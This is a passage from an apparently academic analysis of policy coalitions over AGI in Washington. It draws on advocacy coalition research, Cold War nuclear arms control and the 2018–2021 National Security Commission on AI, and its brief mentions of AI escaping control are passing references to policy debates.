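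Ingold and colleagues tested three explanations for who agreed with whom. Organisations might see the issue the same way because they share an ideology or work at the same level of government. They might follow the lead of a scientific body or a powerful organisation. Or they might know each other from earlier work or from the same consultations and working groups.

Ordinary regression assumes that observations are independent, but links in a network are not. If two organisations both agree with a third, they probably agree with each other. The study therefore used an exponential random graph model, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a link while allowing for such patterns. An estimate of *b* means that the factor multiplies the odds of a link by *e* to the power *b*, so zero means no effect. In this table, "yes" marks a statistically significant positive effect.

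| What might make one organisation agree with another | UK | Neuchâtel | Bern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are left-wing or green | Yes (0.42) | Yes (0.48) | No (0.02) |
| Both are right-wing or pro-business | No (0.04) | No (0.36) | No (−0.90) |
| Both work at the same level of government | Not tested | No (0.19) | No (0.87) |
| The other is a scientific body | No (0.07) | Not tested | Not tested |
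| The other has a reputation for power | Yes (0.88) | No (0.45) | Yes (2.60) |
| They worked together before | Yes (0.44) | Yes (1.14) | Yes (1.16) |
| They took part in the same venues | Yes (0.11) | Yes (0.42) | No (0.00) |

Earlier collaboration was the only factor that mattered in all three places. It raised the odds of agreement by about half in the UK and roughly tripled them in the two cantons. Ingold and colleagues concluded that organisations facing a new issue rely far more on former contacts than on shared ideology or leadership.

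That claim is a little too strong for the UK, where a shared left-green ideology had almost the same effect as earlier collaboration. Former contacts stand out because they mattered in every place studied, while the other factors mattered only in some. Ingold and colleagues offer reasons for some of these differences. In Neuchâtel, the cantonal government had been negotiating with gas companies and probably lost the trust of others as a result. Bern had no drilling project to oppose, and agreeing to stop a particular project is easier than agreeing on how to regulate a technology. British scientific bodies had no special following, perhaps because scientists disagreed about fracking.

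The last two points are bad signs for a shared-risk coalition on AGI. Its supporters worry about a technology that does not exist yet, so they have nothing as definite as a drilling site to oppose. They also rely heavily on scientists whose views other scientists dispute.

One weakness of the study is that organisations may have worked together earlier because they already thought alike. The researchers sorted them only into broad ideological groups, so the apparent effect of past collaboration may partly reflect finer agreement that those groups miss. The survey also measured whether an organisation thought it agreed with another, which falls short of forming a coalition. This perceived agreement did not tend to be mutual in any of the three cases, which fits the idea that the organisations did not yet know each other's positions.

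Ingold and colleagues (2025) measured coordination directly, using 2014 data on fracking in Neuchâtel and 2022 surveys on food waste and antibiotic resistance in Switzerland. They grouped organisations once by policy core beliefs and again by preferred policy instruments, and the two groupings did not match well. Organisations often coordinated as much with the other group as with their own.

Small groups with something specific to defend cooperated most closely. In Neuchâtel, four organisations that opposed a ban on fracking had 58 percent of the possible links among themselves, compared with 30 percent in the large group that favoured restrictions. But four organisations have only twelve possible links, so one or two different answers would have changed the figure considerably. The study also included no long-established subsystem for comparison, so it could not show that new issues are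 special.

It can be hard to tell whether an existing subsystem has absorbed an issue. A conference draft by Ingold, Wiget and colleagues (2023), *New issues on the agenda*, classifies fracking in Neuchâtel as absorbed by the canton's existing subsystem for natural resources, while the 2017 and 2025 studies treat it as a nascent subsystem. Since researchers who know the case well have classified it both ways, an analyst should settle the criteria for absorption before looking at the outcome for AGI.

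The draft also describes how antibiotic resistance left an older subsystem in Switzerland. Authorities first dealt with it as a matter of water protection, but some of the people involved thought this neglected human health and built a separate subsystem. AGI could leave China policy in a similar way if people working in that field came to think that treating it as a matter of competition left out the main danger.

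### Discovery, differentiation and consolidation

A single survey cannot show how coalitions develop. *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic and Leifeld, 2025) compares two periods of the British debate on COVID-19, using organisations' statements in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Telegraph*. The data include 523 statements from 113 organisations for 9 to 22 March 2020, shortly before the first national lockdown, and 1,631 statements from 248 organisations for 14 October to 5 November, the weeks before the second.

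Each statement supported or opposed one of 91 proposals, such as closing schools. Garic and Leifeld linked two organisations that agreed on more proposals than they disagreed on. To look for clusters, they used an algorithm that repeatedly removes the link most important for holding the network together.

In March, one large cluster in the middle included the prime minister, health officials, universities and the World Health Organization, all looking for anything that might work. Organisations in smaller clusters at the edge wanted protection for the groups they represented. Charities sought it for the poor and homeless, unions and business groups for firms and their workers, and airlines for their industry. Garic and Leifeld call this stage discovery. They think organisations with a narrow membership can form clear demands early because these organisations see at once how a new problem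 will hurt their members.

By the autumn the large cluster had split, a stage called differentiation. One group supported the government's limited restrictions. Another, which included the government's scientific advisers and the Labour Party, thought they were too lax. Police organisations called for tougher enforcement, while religious bodies and some Conservatives worried about civil liberties.

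In the third stage, consolidation, the small clusters merge into two or more large coalitions because they have limited time and money and each fears that its opponents will unite first. Garic and Leifeld did not observe this stage, because their data end in November 2020. They inferred it from the lines of conflict they could already see, which reappeared in later arguments about vaccination.

They acknowledge that the British case cannot confirm the model, because they built the model from the same data they use to illustrate it. They also chose how finely to divide the network partly by which division made theoretical sense. Newspapers tend to quote ministers and report conflict, so the clusters may reflect what journalists found interesting as well as what organisations believed.

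The Senate hearings of 2023 look like the discovery stage because they included many different proposals. Under the model, people would next divide over these proposals and later form coalitions.

Absorption would cut that process short. Garic and Leifeld accept that people may sometimes join coalitions at once because of older convictions, but think this is unlikely when an issue is entirely new and very serious. AGI may not have been entirely new to Washington, where politicians had talked about AI as a contest with China since 2016.

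### Carrying the framework into foreign policy

For a long time, researchers used the framework mainly for domestic policy. Sabatier and Weible counted 54 case studies from the years after 1998, of which 26 dealt with the environment or energy and 28 with economic or social issues. In 2021, Roberta Haar and Jonathan Pierce argued in *Foreign Policy Change from an Advocacy Coalition Framework Perspective* that the framework could also help explain changes in foreign policy.

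Some of the framework's assumptions fit foreign policy badly. Early versions assumed that a major change needs broad support and the approval of several institutions, as most big laws do in the United States. But a president can change an export rule or open talks with Beijing without a vote in Congress, which fits Krasner's point about the president's power. A coalition might therefore win by persuading one person and lose its gains when that person leaves office.

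The framework also defines a subsystem by its territory, but China policy in Washington is about the actions of another government. Chinese officials are outside the subsystem, and Chinese decisions affect it as external shocks. A treaty would add an international level, but Sabatier and Weible note that this level has very little power over national governments. This is a bigger problem for the shared-risk side, whose remedy requires other countries to cooperate, than for the China-competition coalition, which can do much of what it wants through American law alone.

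Secrecy is another difficulty. In the framework, researchers play a large part in policy because they can argue about evidence, but outside researchers cannot check secret intelligence about Chinese AI.

The devil shift is about opponents within a subsystem, so applying it to a foreign government would stretch the idea. That makes it a poor fit for explaining why people in Washington kept describing China as catching up. A domestic example would be someone who treats American supporters of international cooperation as agents of Beijing.

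### The prediction for AGI

When AGI became an issue in Washington, most officials and legislators had no settled view of it and did not know who would agree with them. If the fracking study is a good guide, they would have turned to people they had already worked with. The network that already linked the largest number of them would then have gained the most newcomers, and its members' view of the problem would have spread through those contacts.

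The fracking data suggest how this could happen. In all three places, organisations that agreed with the same third organisation tended to agree with each other. In a dense network, where most members know one another, a newcomer who starts with one contact soon hears the same view from several others. This inference goes further than the study, because Ingold and colleagues compared pairs of organisations and did not test whether denser networks win.

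As with the "nearest" office in Allison's Model II, one has to decide beforehand which network was densest. Several networks might have taken up AGI in 2023, including those of people who worked on China, critics of social media companies, and AI safety researchers and their funders. The safety researchers may well have been the most closely connected, but few of them held public office. A fair test would count only the contacts that people with policymaking authority had with each other before May 2023, such as serving on the same commission or working on the same bill.

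Allison's models predict that the treatment of AGI depends on which office or action channel receives it, while the ACF predicts that it depends more on whom the people there already know. So a new AI office would adopt the China framing if its staff came from the China network. The ACF also predicts that the framing will survive a change of president, because policy core beliefs are more stable than opinions about instruments. The reversal on chip sales between Biden and Trump is consistent with this only if the sales were a secondary matter. If they were the central dispute in China policy, there may have been two coalitions that both talked about a race.

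The prediction would be wrong if people who took up AGI after 2023 mostly found new partners who shared their view of the danger and left old colleagues who did not. It would also be wrong if a looser network prevailed, or if the sides on AGI did not match the sides on China. If organisations adopted the China framing before they got to know the coalition, those contacts cannot have caused them to adopt it.

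Shared belief is the most serious rival explanation, because people who had worked together on China probably already agreed about a good deal. Researchers could test this by looking at people whose convictions differed from those of their contacts, such as a legislator who had worked closely with the China-competition coalition but doubted that China was the central problem. If such people followed their convictions on AGI, former contacts would explain little.

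A new subsystem can take up to a decade to mature, and by late 2026 AGI had been an issue in Washington for little more than three years. The lack of a strong shared-risk coalition by then is therefore weak evidence that none will form. If one formed and lasted, and most of its members had never worked together before, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

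## Nuclear arms control, where a shared danger did produce a coalition

Long before AGI, Washington had to deal with nuclear weapons, a technology that endangered its builders as much as their rivals. From the late 1950s, a group of American scientists and strategists argued that the United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to prevent nuclear war. Under President Kennedy, they gained government posts and an agency devoted to arms control. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which each gave up nearly all defence against the other's missiles. Competition with the Soviet Union dominated American policy throughout these years, so a theory of absorption has to explain why Washington did not treat nuclear weapons only as a contest to win.

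*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits the experts, whom it calls an epistemic community, meaning a network of people with a recognised claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Unlike an advocacy coalition, an epistemic community depends on outsiders accepting its expertise. In the terms of the advocacy coalition framework, Adler's experts were the core of a coalition that later took in officials and senators.

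### Why a defence could be dangerous

In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, two American writers disagreed about how the atomic bomb would change war. Bernard Brodie thought that the armed forces, whose chief purpose had been to win wars, now had to avert them. William Borden expected countries to fight nuclear wars much as they had fought earlier wars, by attacking each other's forces, and thought that one side could win.

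The arms controllers took Brodie's side and worked out how a war might start even if nobody wanted it. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the Air Force, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. Their vulnerability was a reason to protect American weapons better. The economist Thomas Schelling and others saw that Americans also had reason to want Soviet weapons to be safe from attack, because a government that expects to lose its weapons may fire them first.

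Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in the open, and a missile fired at an enemy missile destroys it nine times out of ten. If one country fires first, the other may have only about 10 missiles left to fire back. In a crisis both governments would feel pressure to fire first, and a false alarm might be enough to make one of them do it. If both hide their missiles in submarines, so that a first strike destroys only 10 of them, the attacker faces the other 90 and both governments can wait.

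A defence that can shoot down 10 missiles is almost useless against an attack by 100. But if the country that has it fires first and destroys 90 of the other side's 100 missiles in the open, the defence can stop the 10 that survive. So even a modest defence makes a first strike more attractive, and the other side will probably build more missiles to overcome it.

People whose job was to defend the country found this hard to accept. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who writes that most senior officers found such theories odd. The theories seemed to imply that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles and perhaps should not defend its own cities.

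Some scientists reached similar conclusions by another route. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, was staff director of a 1957 government study on protecting Americans in a nuclear war. The study convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts. Scientists who wanted full disarmament also joined, because they accepted arms control as a temporary measure. Adler describes the community as several factions that shared some views and opposed the same rivals. The factions agreed on how a war might start but not on whether nuclear weapons should exist.

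The idea then reached a wider audience. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn 1960 issue to arms control, and an enlarged edition the next year sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies.

### From weapons work to the White House

Many of these people knew each other from weapons work, either in wartime laboratories such as those of the Manhattan Project or in summer studies for the military. Adler notes that this experience was still a useful qualification for a scientific adviser when he wrote. The fracking study likewise found that organisations facing a new issue turn to former contacts. But these contacts came from the competition with the Soviet Union, and the coalition they produced wanted to restrain part of that competition. Former contacts may therefore be a better guide to who will work together than to what those people will want.

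The fear of falling behind also brought the scientists into the White House. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, President Eisenhower appointed a science advisory committee whose 18 members included Wiesner and the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi. Eisenhower already believed that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and said, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

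In August 1958 Eisenhower's administration set up a Committee of Principals to coordinate arms control policy. The secretary of state chaired it, and its other members were the secretary of defence, the heads of the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, and the president's science adviser. In Allison's terms this was an action channel, and the scientists had a seat in it but did not control it. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, supported arms control only if the concessions were acceptable and it raised American prestige abroad.

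Kennedy was more receptive. He made Wiesner his science adviser, and other academics who favoured arms control took jobs in the White House and the Pentagon. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), by 73 votes to 14 in the Senate and 290 to 54 in the House. The agency replaced a small State Department office, and its job was to develop policy, support research and manage negotiations. Its first director, William Foster, was a Republican and a former deputy secretary of defence, which may have made it harder to accuse the agency of weakness.

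ACDA outlasted the Soviet Union and closed in 1999. Its history fits Drezner's finding that separate agencies tend to survive but have less influence. Its second director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation to the strategic arms talks that began in 1969, but Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, settled important points in private with the Soviet ambassador. The agency gave people a place to work on arms control every day, but the president still decided who would negotiate the agreement.

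### Reaching Moscow

A treaty also needed Soviet leaders who accepted the argument. In 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack. The Western experts often said they should be able to convince the other side by logic, but the talks ended without agreement. A few years later, RAND analysts observed that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in the technical approach to arms control.

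Informal meetings gave the Americans more time. Since 1957, the Pugwash conferences had let scientists from both blocs discuss ideas without speaking for their governments. In early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India. From 1965, a smaller group around the Harvard chemist Paul Doty met with Soviet colleagues for ten years. In Adler's account, American experts developed the idea, their government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union.

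The timing is consistent with this but does not prove it. One scholar whom Adler cites dates the change in Soviet military doctrine to the end of 1966, and another found Soviet articles from 1964 and 1965 discussing such a change. These dates all fall after the Udaipur paper, but also after the Cuban missile crisis, when observers had begun to notice more Soviet interest in arms control. The new thinking took time to reach the Soviet leadership. In June 1967 McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were dangerous, and Kosygin angrily rejected the idea.

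At home, the arms controllers came close to losing. In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what looked like part of a missile defence system, and in 1967 the Johnson administration announced its own, Sentinel, with 17 planned sites. Scientists attacked it in print and before Congress. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 percent of the scientists who usually spoke or advised on defence opposed such systems. Nixon kept the components but renamed the plan Safeguard and changed it to protect mainly missile silos. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 over whether to go ahead. The 1972 treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each.

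### Would the treaty have happened without the experts?

Two rational governments might have signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without any epistemic community. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based missiles. Missile defences were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them by building more missiles. Adler himself writes that Soviet leaders saw that the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted official recognition of Soviet equality in weapons, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy.

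These motives explain why Moscow wanted an agreement, but they explain less well why it accepted this one. A government worried about cost could have asked for limits on missiles alone, and Kosygin's anger suggests that giving up defences was not an obvious choice. The American experts offered a reason to see defences as the danger, but Soviet planners may have worked this out for themselves, or may simply have feared that the American system would be better than theirs. Historians would need Soviet records to decide, and John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that they have few.

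Maurer argues that arms control can serve competition as well as restrain it. Some people want it to reduce arsenals and weaken the groups that promote war. Others want it to limit the weapons that reward striking first. A third aim is to gain an advantage by restricting a dangerous rival more than oneself. He argues that supporters of the 1972 treaty managed to pursue all three aims together, partly because some expected their benefits soon and others much later. In a later book based on newly opened archives, Maurer writes that Nixon, Kissinger and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, used the talks to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where America was stronger.

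A second agreement signed in 1972 supports him. It limited the number of missile launchers for five years but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was already fitting its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations*, a working paper, concludes that the agreement spurred the arms race and led to a sizable build-up. By the arms controllers' own reasoning this was a serious failure, because ten missiles with ten warheads each can attack 100 missiles, which again gives an advantage to the side that fires first.

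The arms controllers won limits on missile defences, which half the Senate did not want to pay for, but not on multiple warheads, where the United States was ahead. They seem to have succeeded where people who cared mainly about competition could accept the same limits for their own reasons.

The historian Benjamin Wilson doubts that the arms controllers were a separate force. Interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says they represented weapons contractors and other powerful military institutions. American strategists were talking about protecting their weapons before they had a theory of stability, and they often used the theory to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. They also dismissed disarmament as utopian and always asked for more weapons research. Wilson calls this outlook the "doctrine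 of development without deployment" (quoted in Matias 2026, *Strange Stability*, a response to Wilson's book of the same name).

If Wilson is right, the defence establishment absorbed the demand for disarmament and turned it into arms control. Wohlstetter's work on vulnerable bombers fits Wilson's order of events, and the 1972 treaty restricted what each country could deploy while leaving room for research. But contractors' interests do not easily explain why so many scientists with ties to weapons work fought Sentinel, which would have meant large contracts.

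Absorption was probably partial. Both countries kept their laboratories and large arsenals, but three changes in how the issue was handled count against absorption under the first three questions for AGI. The issue had a new agency, officials defined the danger as one both countries faced, and they dealt with it through a treaty that limited their own weapons.

### Five conditions, and a failure in 1946

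Adler's account suggests five conditions that help a coalition form around a shared danger and influence policy. For comparison, in an earlier attempt at nuclear restraint, the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations in June 1946 that the United States place its atomic weapons production under an international authority and that other countries agree not to make such weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

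| Condition | Arms control, 1958–1972 | The Baruch plan, 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed diagnosis | Yes: rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental and pre-emptive war | No: strategists disagreed about whether anyone could win a nuclear war |
| A dedicated office | Yes: ACDA, from 1961 | No: a State Department committee prepared the ground |
| A patron in the White House | Yes: Kennedy | In part: President Truman backed the plan but left the negotiations to Baruch |
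| A counterpart abroad | Yes: Soviet scientists, at Pugwash and in the Doty group | No |
| A frightening event | Yes: the missile crisis of 1962 | Yes: Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

Fear alone was not enough in 1946. The missile crisis cannot have created the later coalition, because the books, the White House posts and the agency all came before it. The crisis more likely served as an external shock that helped people already in place get results. Within a year, the two governments set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

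The comparison cannot separate the effects of the five conditions from those of the balance of power. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so the Soviet Union had little reason to accept a plan that would stop it from building one. An explanation based on parity would also predict failure in 1946 and success in 1972.

A wider problem with drawing conditions from a success is that the same conditions may have been present in failures. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on epistemic communities has looked narrowly at scientists, in single cases, which makes it hard to know how often experts with the same advantages failed. The five conditions are therefore a hypothesis. A lasting shared-risk coalition that influenced policy without most of them would count against it, as would a case in which all five were present and no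 such coalition formed.

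## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

In August 2018, the U.S. Congress used its annual defence authorisation act to set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The commission was temporary, unlike the permanent agency that nuclear arms controllers had from 1961. Its members had to find ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" to meet the country's security and defence needs. In their final report of March 2021, they presented AI as a competition with China. The report gave the China-competition coalition a detailed plan two years before the Senate heard testimony about AGI.

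### The mandate and the members

The act listed ten topics for the commission to study, none of which named China. They included American competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, research funding, the workforce, ethics and data standards. Another was the risk of military AI, American or foreign, including the danger that it could escalate a conflict. The last was anything else relevant to the common defence. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained the commission's early papers under freedom of information law and published them as NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

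The commission had close ties to the military. The bill first introduced in Congress let it spend up to $10 million of the Defense Department's money. According to LittleSis, a database on influential people and organisations, the department also helped with offices, hiring and contracts. At a later U.S. House hearing, the chair welcomed four members of "a commission created by this committee", meaning the Armed Services Committee, which drafts the House version of the defence act.

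Members of Congress, the defence secretary and the commerce secretary chose the 15 commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Most came from technology companies, government or research institutes.

| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | Eric Schmidt, chair (former head of Google); Safra Catz (Oracle); Andrew Jassy (Amazon Web Services); Eric Horvitz (Microsoft); Andrew Moore (Google) |
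| Government | Robert Work, vice chair (former deputy defence secretary); Katharina McFarland (former head of Army procurement); Jason Matheny (former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm); Mignon Clyburn (former communications regulator) |
| Investment | Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies); Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners, and founder of In-Q-Tel) |
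| Research institutes and universities | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory); Kenneth Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition); José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University); William Mark (SRI International) |

Some commissioners worked for companies that could gain from their advice. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all sell cloud computing, and the commission later recommended a national research infrastructure that would include it. At least one commissioner, Matheny, knew the literature on existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival, because he had studied them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

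The commissioners started work in the spring of 2019 and sent Congress recommendations as they went along. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report lists an initial report, two interim reports, two quarterly memoranda and five public sessions. The commissioners also supplied draft bills and executive orders, so that Congress and the president could act quickly. In NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari thanked agencies for lending civilian and military staff, and members of Congress and their aides for working closely with the commission.

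People who worried about shared risks also had a chance to influence the report. In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley jointly submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. They accepted that the United States should try to keep its lead, but argued that competition between great powers "cannot be the sole focus" of American thinking about AI and security. They warned of arms races, accidents, and systems whose objectives did not match human goals. Citing the Pugwash conferences as a precedent, they asked for regular talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies.

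### What the commissioners told Congress

The commissioners approved their final report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Its 16 chapters were divided into two parts, one on defending the country and the other called "Winning the Technology Competition". Inside Defense, a trade publication, observed that the commissioners framed most of their findings in terms of competition with China.

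NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* said that America's technological lead was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years if trends did not change. It argued that advances in AI "build on themselves" and give a large advantage to whoever moves first. People who fear that China will reach AGI first make a stronger version of the same argument.

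The commissioners wanted the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $1 billion in 2021. Defense One (2021) reported that they also recommended at least $8 billion a year for AI research and development at the Defense Department. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* quotes them calling a $40 billion investment a "modest down payment". They expected federal spending on AI to eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

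Computer chips needed a separate plan because American companies depended on Asian factories for the most advanced ones. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, pay for factories at home, and work with allies to restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. They also wanted the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025 and a new White House council, led by the vice president, to direct technology policy.

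They wanted to keep some ties with China. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that they thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

AGI was already a distant research goal in this plan for staying ahead of China, but a minor one. NSCAI gave it one paragraph, in a background chapter of a January 2021 draft. The commissioners expected more general AI to have an "enormous impact" on the economy, society and security if anyone achieved it, but thought that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They still wanted the United States to work towards it. Their definition of AI, taken from the 2018 act, was broad enough to cover AGI because it included systems "designed to think or act like a human".

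### Safety and talks with rivals

The commissioners treated safety mainly as a condition for using AI. If systems behaved unpredictably, they argued, leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them. They recommended more research on reliability, more testing at the Defense Department, and a senior official for responsible AI in each agency. This kind of safety work helps a government use AI sooner, though it would not necessarily give anyone a reason to stop building a system that worked well but might become too powerful to control.

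The commission took shared danger more seriously when it wrote about weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* rejected a global treaty banning weapons that use AI or choose targets without human help. It argued that countries could not agree on what such a weapon was and that nobody could check compliance without inspecting an opponent's secret code. The commission also expected any promises from Russia and China to be "empty ones".

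But the commissioners worried that AI could start a war nobody wanted, because automated weapons might misread a signal and leave people too little time to step in. This worry resembles the nuclear arms controllers' fear of accidental war, and several of the commission's remedies came from the Cold War.

- **Nuclear weapons.** The United States would declare that only a human could authorise their use, and would ask Russia and China to do the same.
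- **Regular talks with China.** China had resisted a formal dialogue on strategic security for nearly a decade, but the commissioners saw signs that it now wanted to discuss military AI.
- **Rules for encounters.** The three countries could agree on how their autonomous systems should behave near each other. The model was a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.
- **Checking compliance.** American laboratories would look for ways to prove that a weapon obeyed an agreement without revealing how it worked, such as tamper-proof records that foreign inspectors could sample.
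- **Shared safeguards.** The United States could give Russia and China technology that prevents unauthorised use of autonomous weapons. In the 1970s it had shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union.

The three organisations had asked for some of this, including human control of nuclear weapons and more contact with rivals. Their comment may have helped, but human control was already American policy, and the commissioners had other advisers who favoured such measures. The proposed talks covered only military AI. The broader talks on AI safety that the organisations wanted could also have covered a civilian system that escaped its developers' control.

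### The coalition behind the plan

The China-competition coalition was older than the commission's report, and AI was not its first concern. *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* (Kuntz 2024) traces its growth to Chinese spying, theft of American technology, and China's behaviour in the South China Sea. House Republicans formed a China Task Force in May 2020, partly because they blamed China for the pandemic. When they wrote about technology that September, they concentrated on Chinese 5G network equipment and mentioned AI among several "technologies of tomorrow".

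In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create the Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. When Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, and Mike Gallagher, its first chairman, announced it, they called for an end to America's economic dependence on China. The committee can investigate and make recommendations but cannot send bills to the full House. In June 2025 it held a hearing on AGI.

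Another standing body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, dates from 2000. In 2024 it made 32 recommendations, the first of which was a Manhattan Project for AGI, according to MeriTalk. NSCAI's work continued from October 2021 at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation that Schmidt founded and Bajraktari led.

These bodies' work makes the coalition's policy core beliefs fairly clear. Its members believe the main problem is that China may overtake the United States in technologies that decide economic and military power, and they blame China's determination and America's failure to organise. They think the White House and Congress should work with allies to speed up work at home and restrict what China can obtain. Kuntz, a consultant who criticises the movement, writes that losing to China seems to outweigh every other AI risk in the minds of most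 American policymakers and developers.

Members of the coalition disagreed about how far to separate from China. The commissioners thought a complete break would hurt American research, while McCarthy and Gallagher wanted to end economic dependence. In the advocacy coalition framework, this can count as a dispute over secondary beliefs as long as both sides agree on the threat. If they disagree about whether to trade with China at all, the dispute comes close to being about policy core beliefs.

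The framework also requires coordination, and the best evidence of it comes from the commission's own work. Congressional aides, agency staff and commissioners worked together for two years, and some of their drafts became law. NSCAI's *Staff List* names Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz among its outside contributors. In January 2021 they published a report on military AI risks through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the commissioners cited it for their proposal on encounters between autonomous systems. The week the commission's final report appeared, Scharre led a discussion of its chapter on weapons (CNAS, 2021). CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a commentary published the same day as the final report, called the report the start of an effort to protect American technological leadership.

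Scharre and Horowitz contributed to the part of the report that recommended cooperation with China. So not everyone in this network opposed restraint, and the contacts that spread the idea of competition also spread proposals to limit its dangers.

In August 2020, Allison and the commission's chair, Schmidt, published an essay on whether China was beating the United States to AI supremacy. The commission's draft cites it.

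The evidence that companies coordinated with the rest of the coalition is weaker. The defence contractor Booz Allen praised the final report. Alex Karp of Palantir, a software company with large government contracts, said in 2023 that the company wanted people "on the side of the West". Altman wrote in 2024 that the contest to control AI was between democracies and authoritarian states. These executives may have been working with the coalition, or just saying what would help them sell to the government. Gallagher's move from the House to a job running Palantir's defence business is a closer link, but he moved after the committee had started work. A survey asking people whom they worked with, like those on fracking, would be better evidence than speeches.

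### From recommendations to law

Congress put some of the commission's early proposals into the defence act for 2021, before the final report came out. The later record is mixed, with Washington most willing to act on chips.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Pay for chip factories in the United States | Congress provided about $39 billion in subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
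| Restrict China's access to machines for making chips | The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022 |
| Give researchers shared computing power | Congress set up a task force in the 2021 defence act, and a pilot began in January 2024 |
| Raise non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Spending through 2025 stayed far below the path to this target |
| Create a National Technology Foundation | Congress added a technology directorate to the existing National Science Foundation instead |
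| Set up a White House technology council under the vice president | No administration did so |
| Open a government academy for digital specialists | Congress did not create one |
| Seek agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024 |

The commission was not solely responsible for these successes. Congress authorised chip subsidies in the 2021 defence act, two months before the final report, and a chip shortage during the pandemic gave legislators another reason to pay for factories. The commission's influence on the chip controls is easier to trace, because some of its former staff helped design them.

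Allison's Model II helps explain some of the failures. The technology directorate fitted inside an agency that already gave out research grants, while the foundation, the council and the academy all required new organisations. The council would also have taken authority from existing White House offices, which under Model III gives officials a reason to resist it. Neither model explains the subsidies very well, because the Commerce Department had to build a new office to distribute them.

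### Did the mandate decide the answer?

If Model II is right, one should be able to predict the commission's answer from its origins. Armed Services committees wrote its mandate, the Defense Department paid for it, and military officers served on its staff. An analyst who knew only this in 2018 would have expected a report about using AI to preserve American military power, and the final report largely matches. Its treatment of weapons also fits, since the commissioners decided that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that the United States fielded safe autonomous weapons. Bajraktari wrote that Congress had given the commission the mission of maintaining America's advantage in AI, although this was only one of the ten topics.

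The mandate covered international cooperation as well as competition, and risks from American weapons as well as foreign ones, so it did not require the commissioners to make China the central problem. The focus on China seems to have come from what people in Washington already believed. CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), a commentary published in the month the act became law, listed "competition with China" among the concerns behind the act. A commission with the same mandate in 2003 might have written mostly about terrorism, though this is a guess.

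The mandate also left the commissioners free to take up new subjects. During the pandemic they published a series of papers on AI and infectious disease, which was not among the ten topics. They could also have written a paper on losing control of advanced AI, and the three organisations had already told them that systems might pursue the wrong objectives. They probably gave loss of control little space because they thought AGI was decades away.

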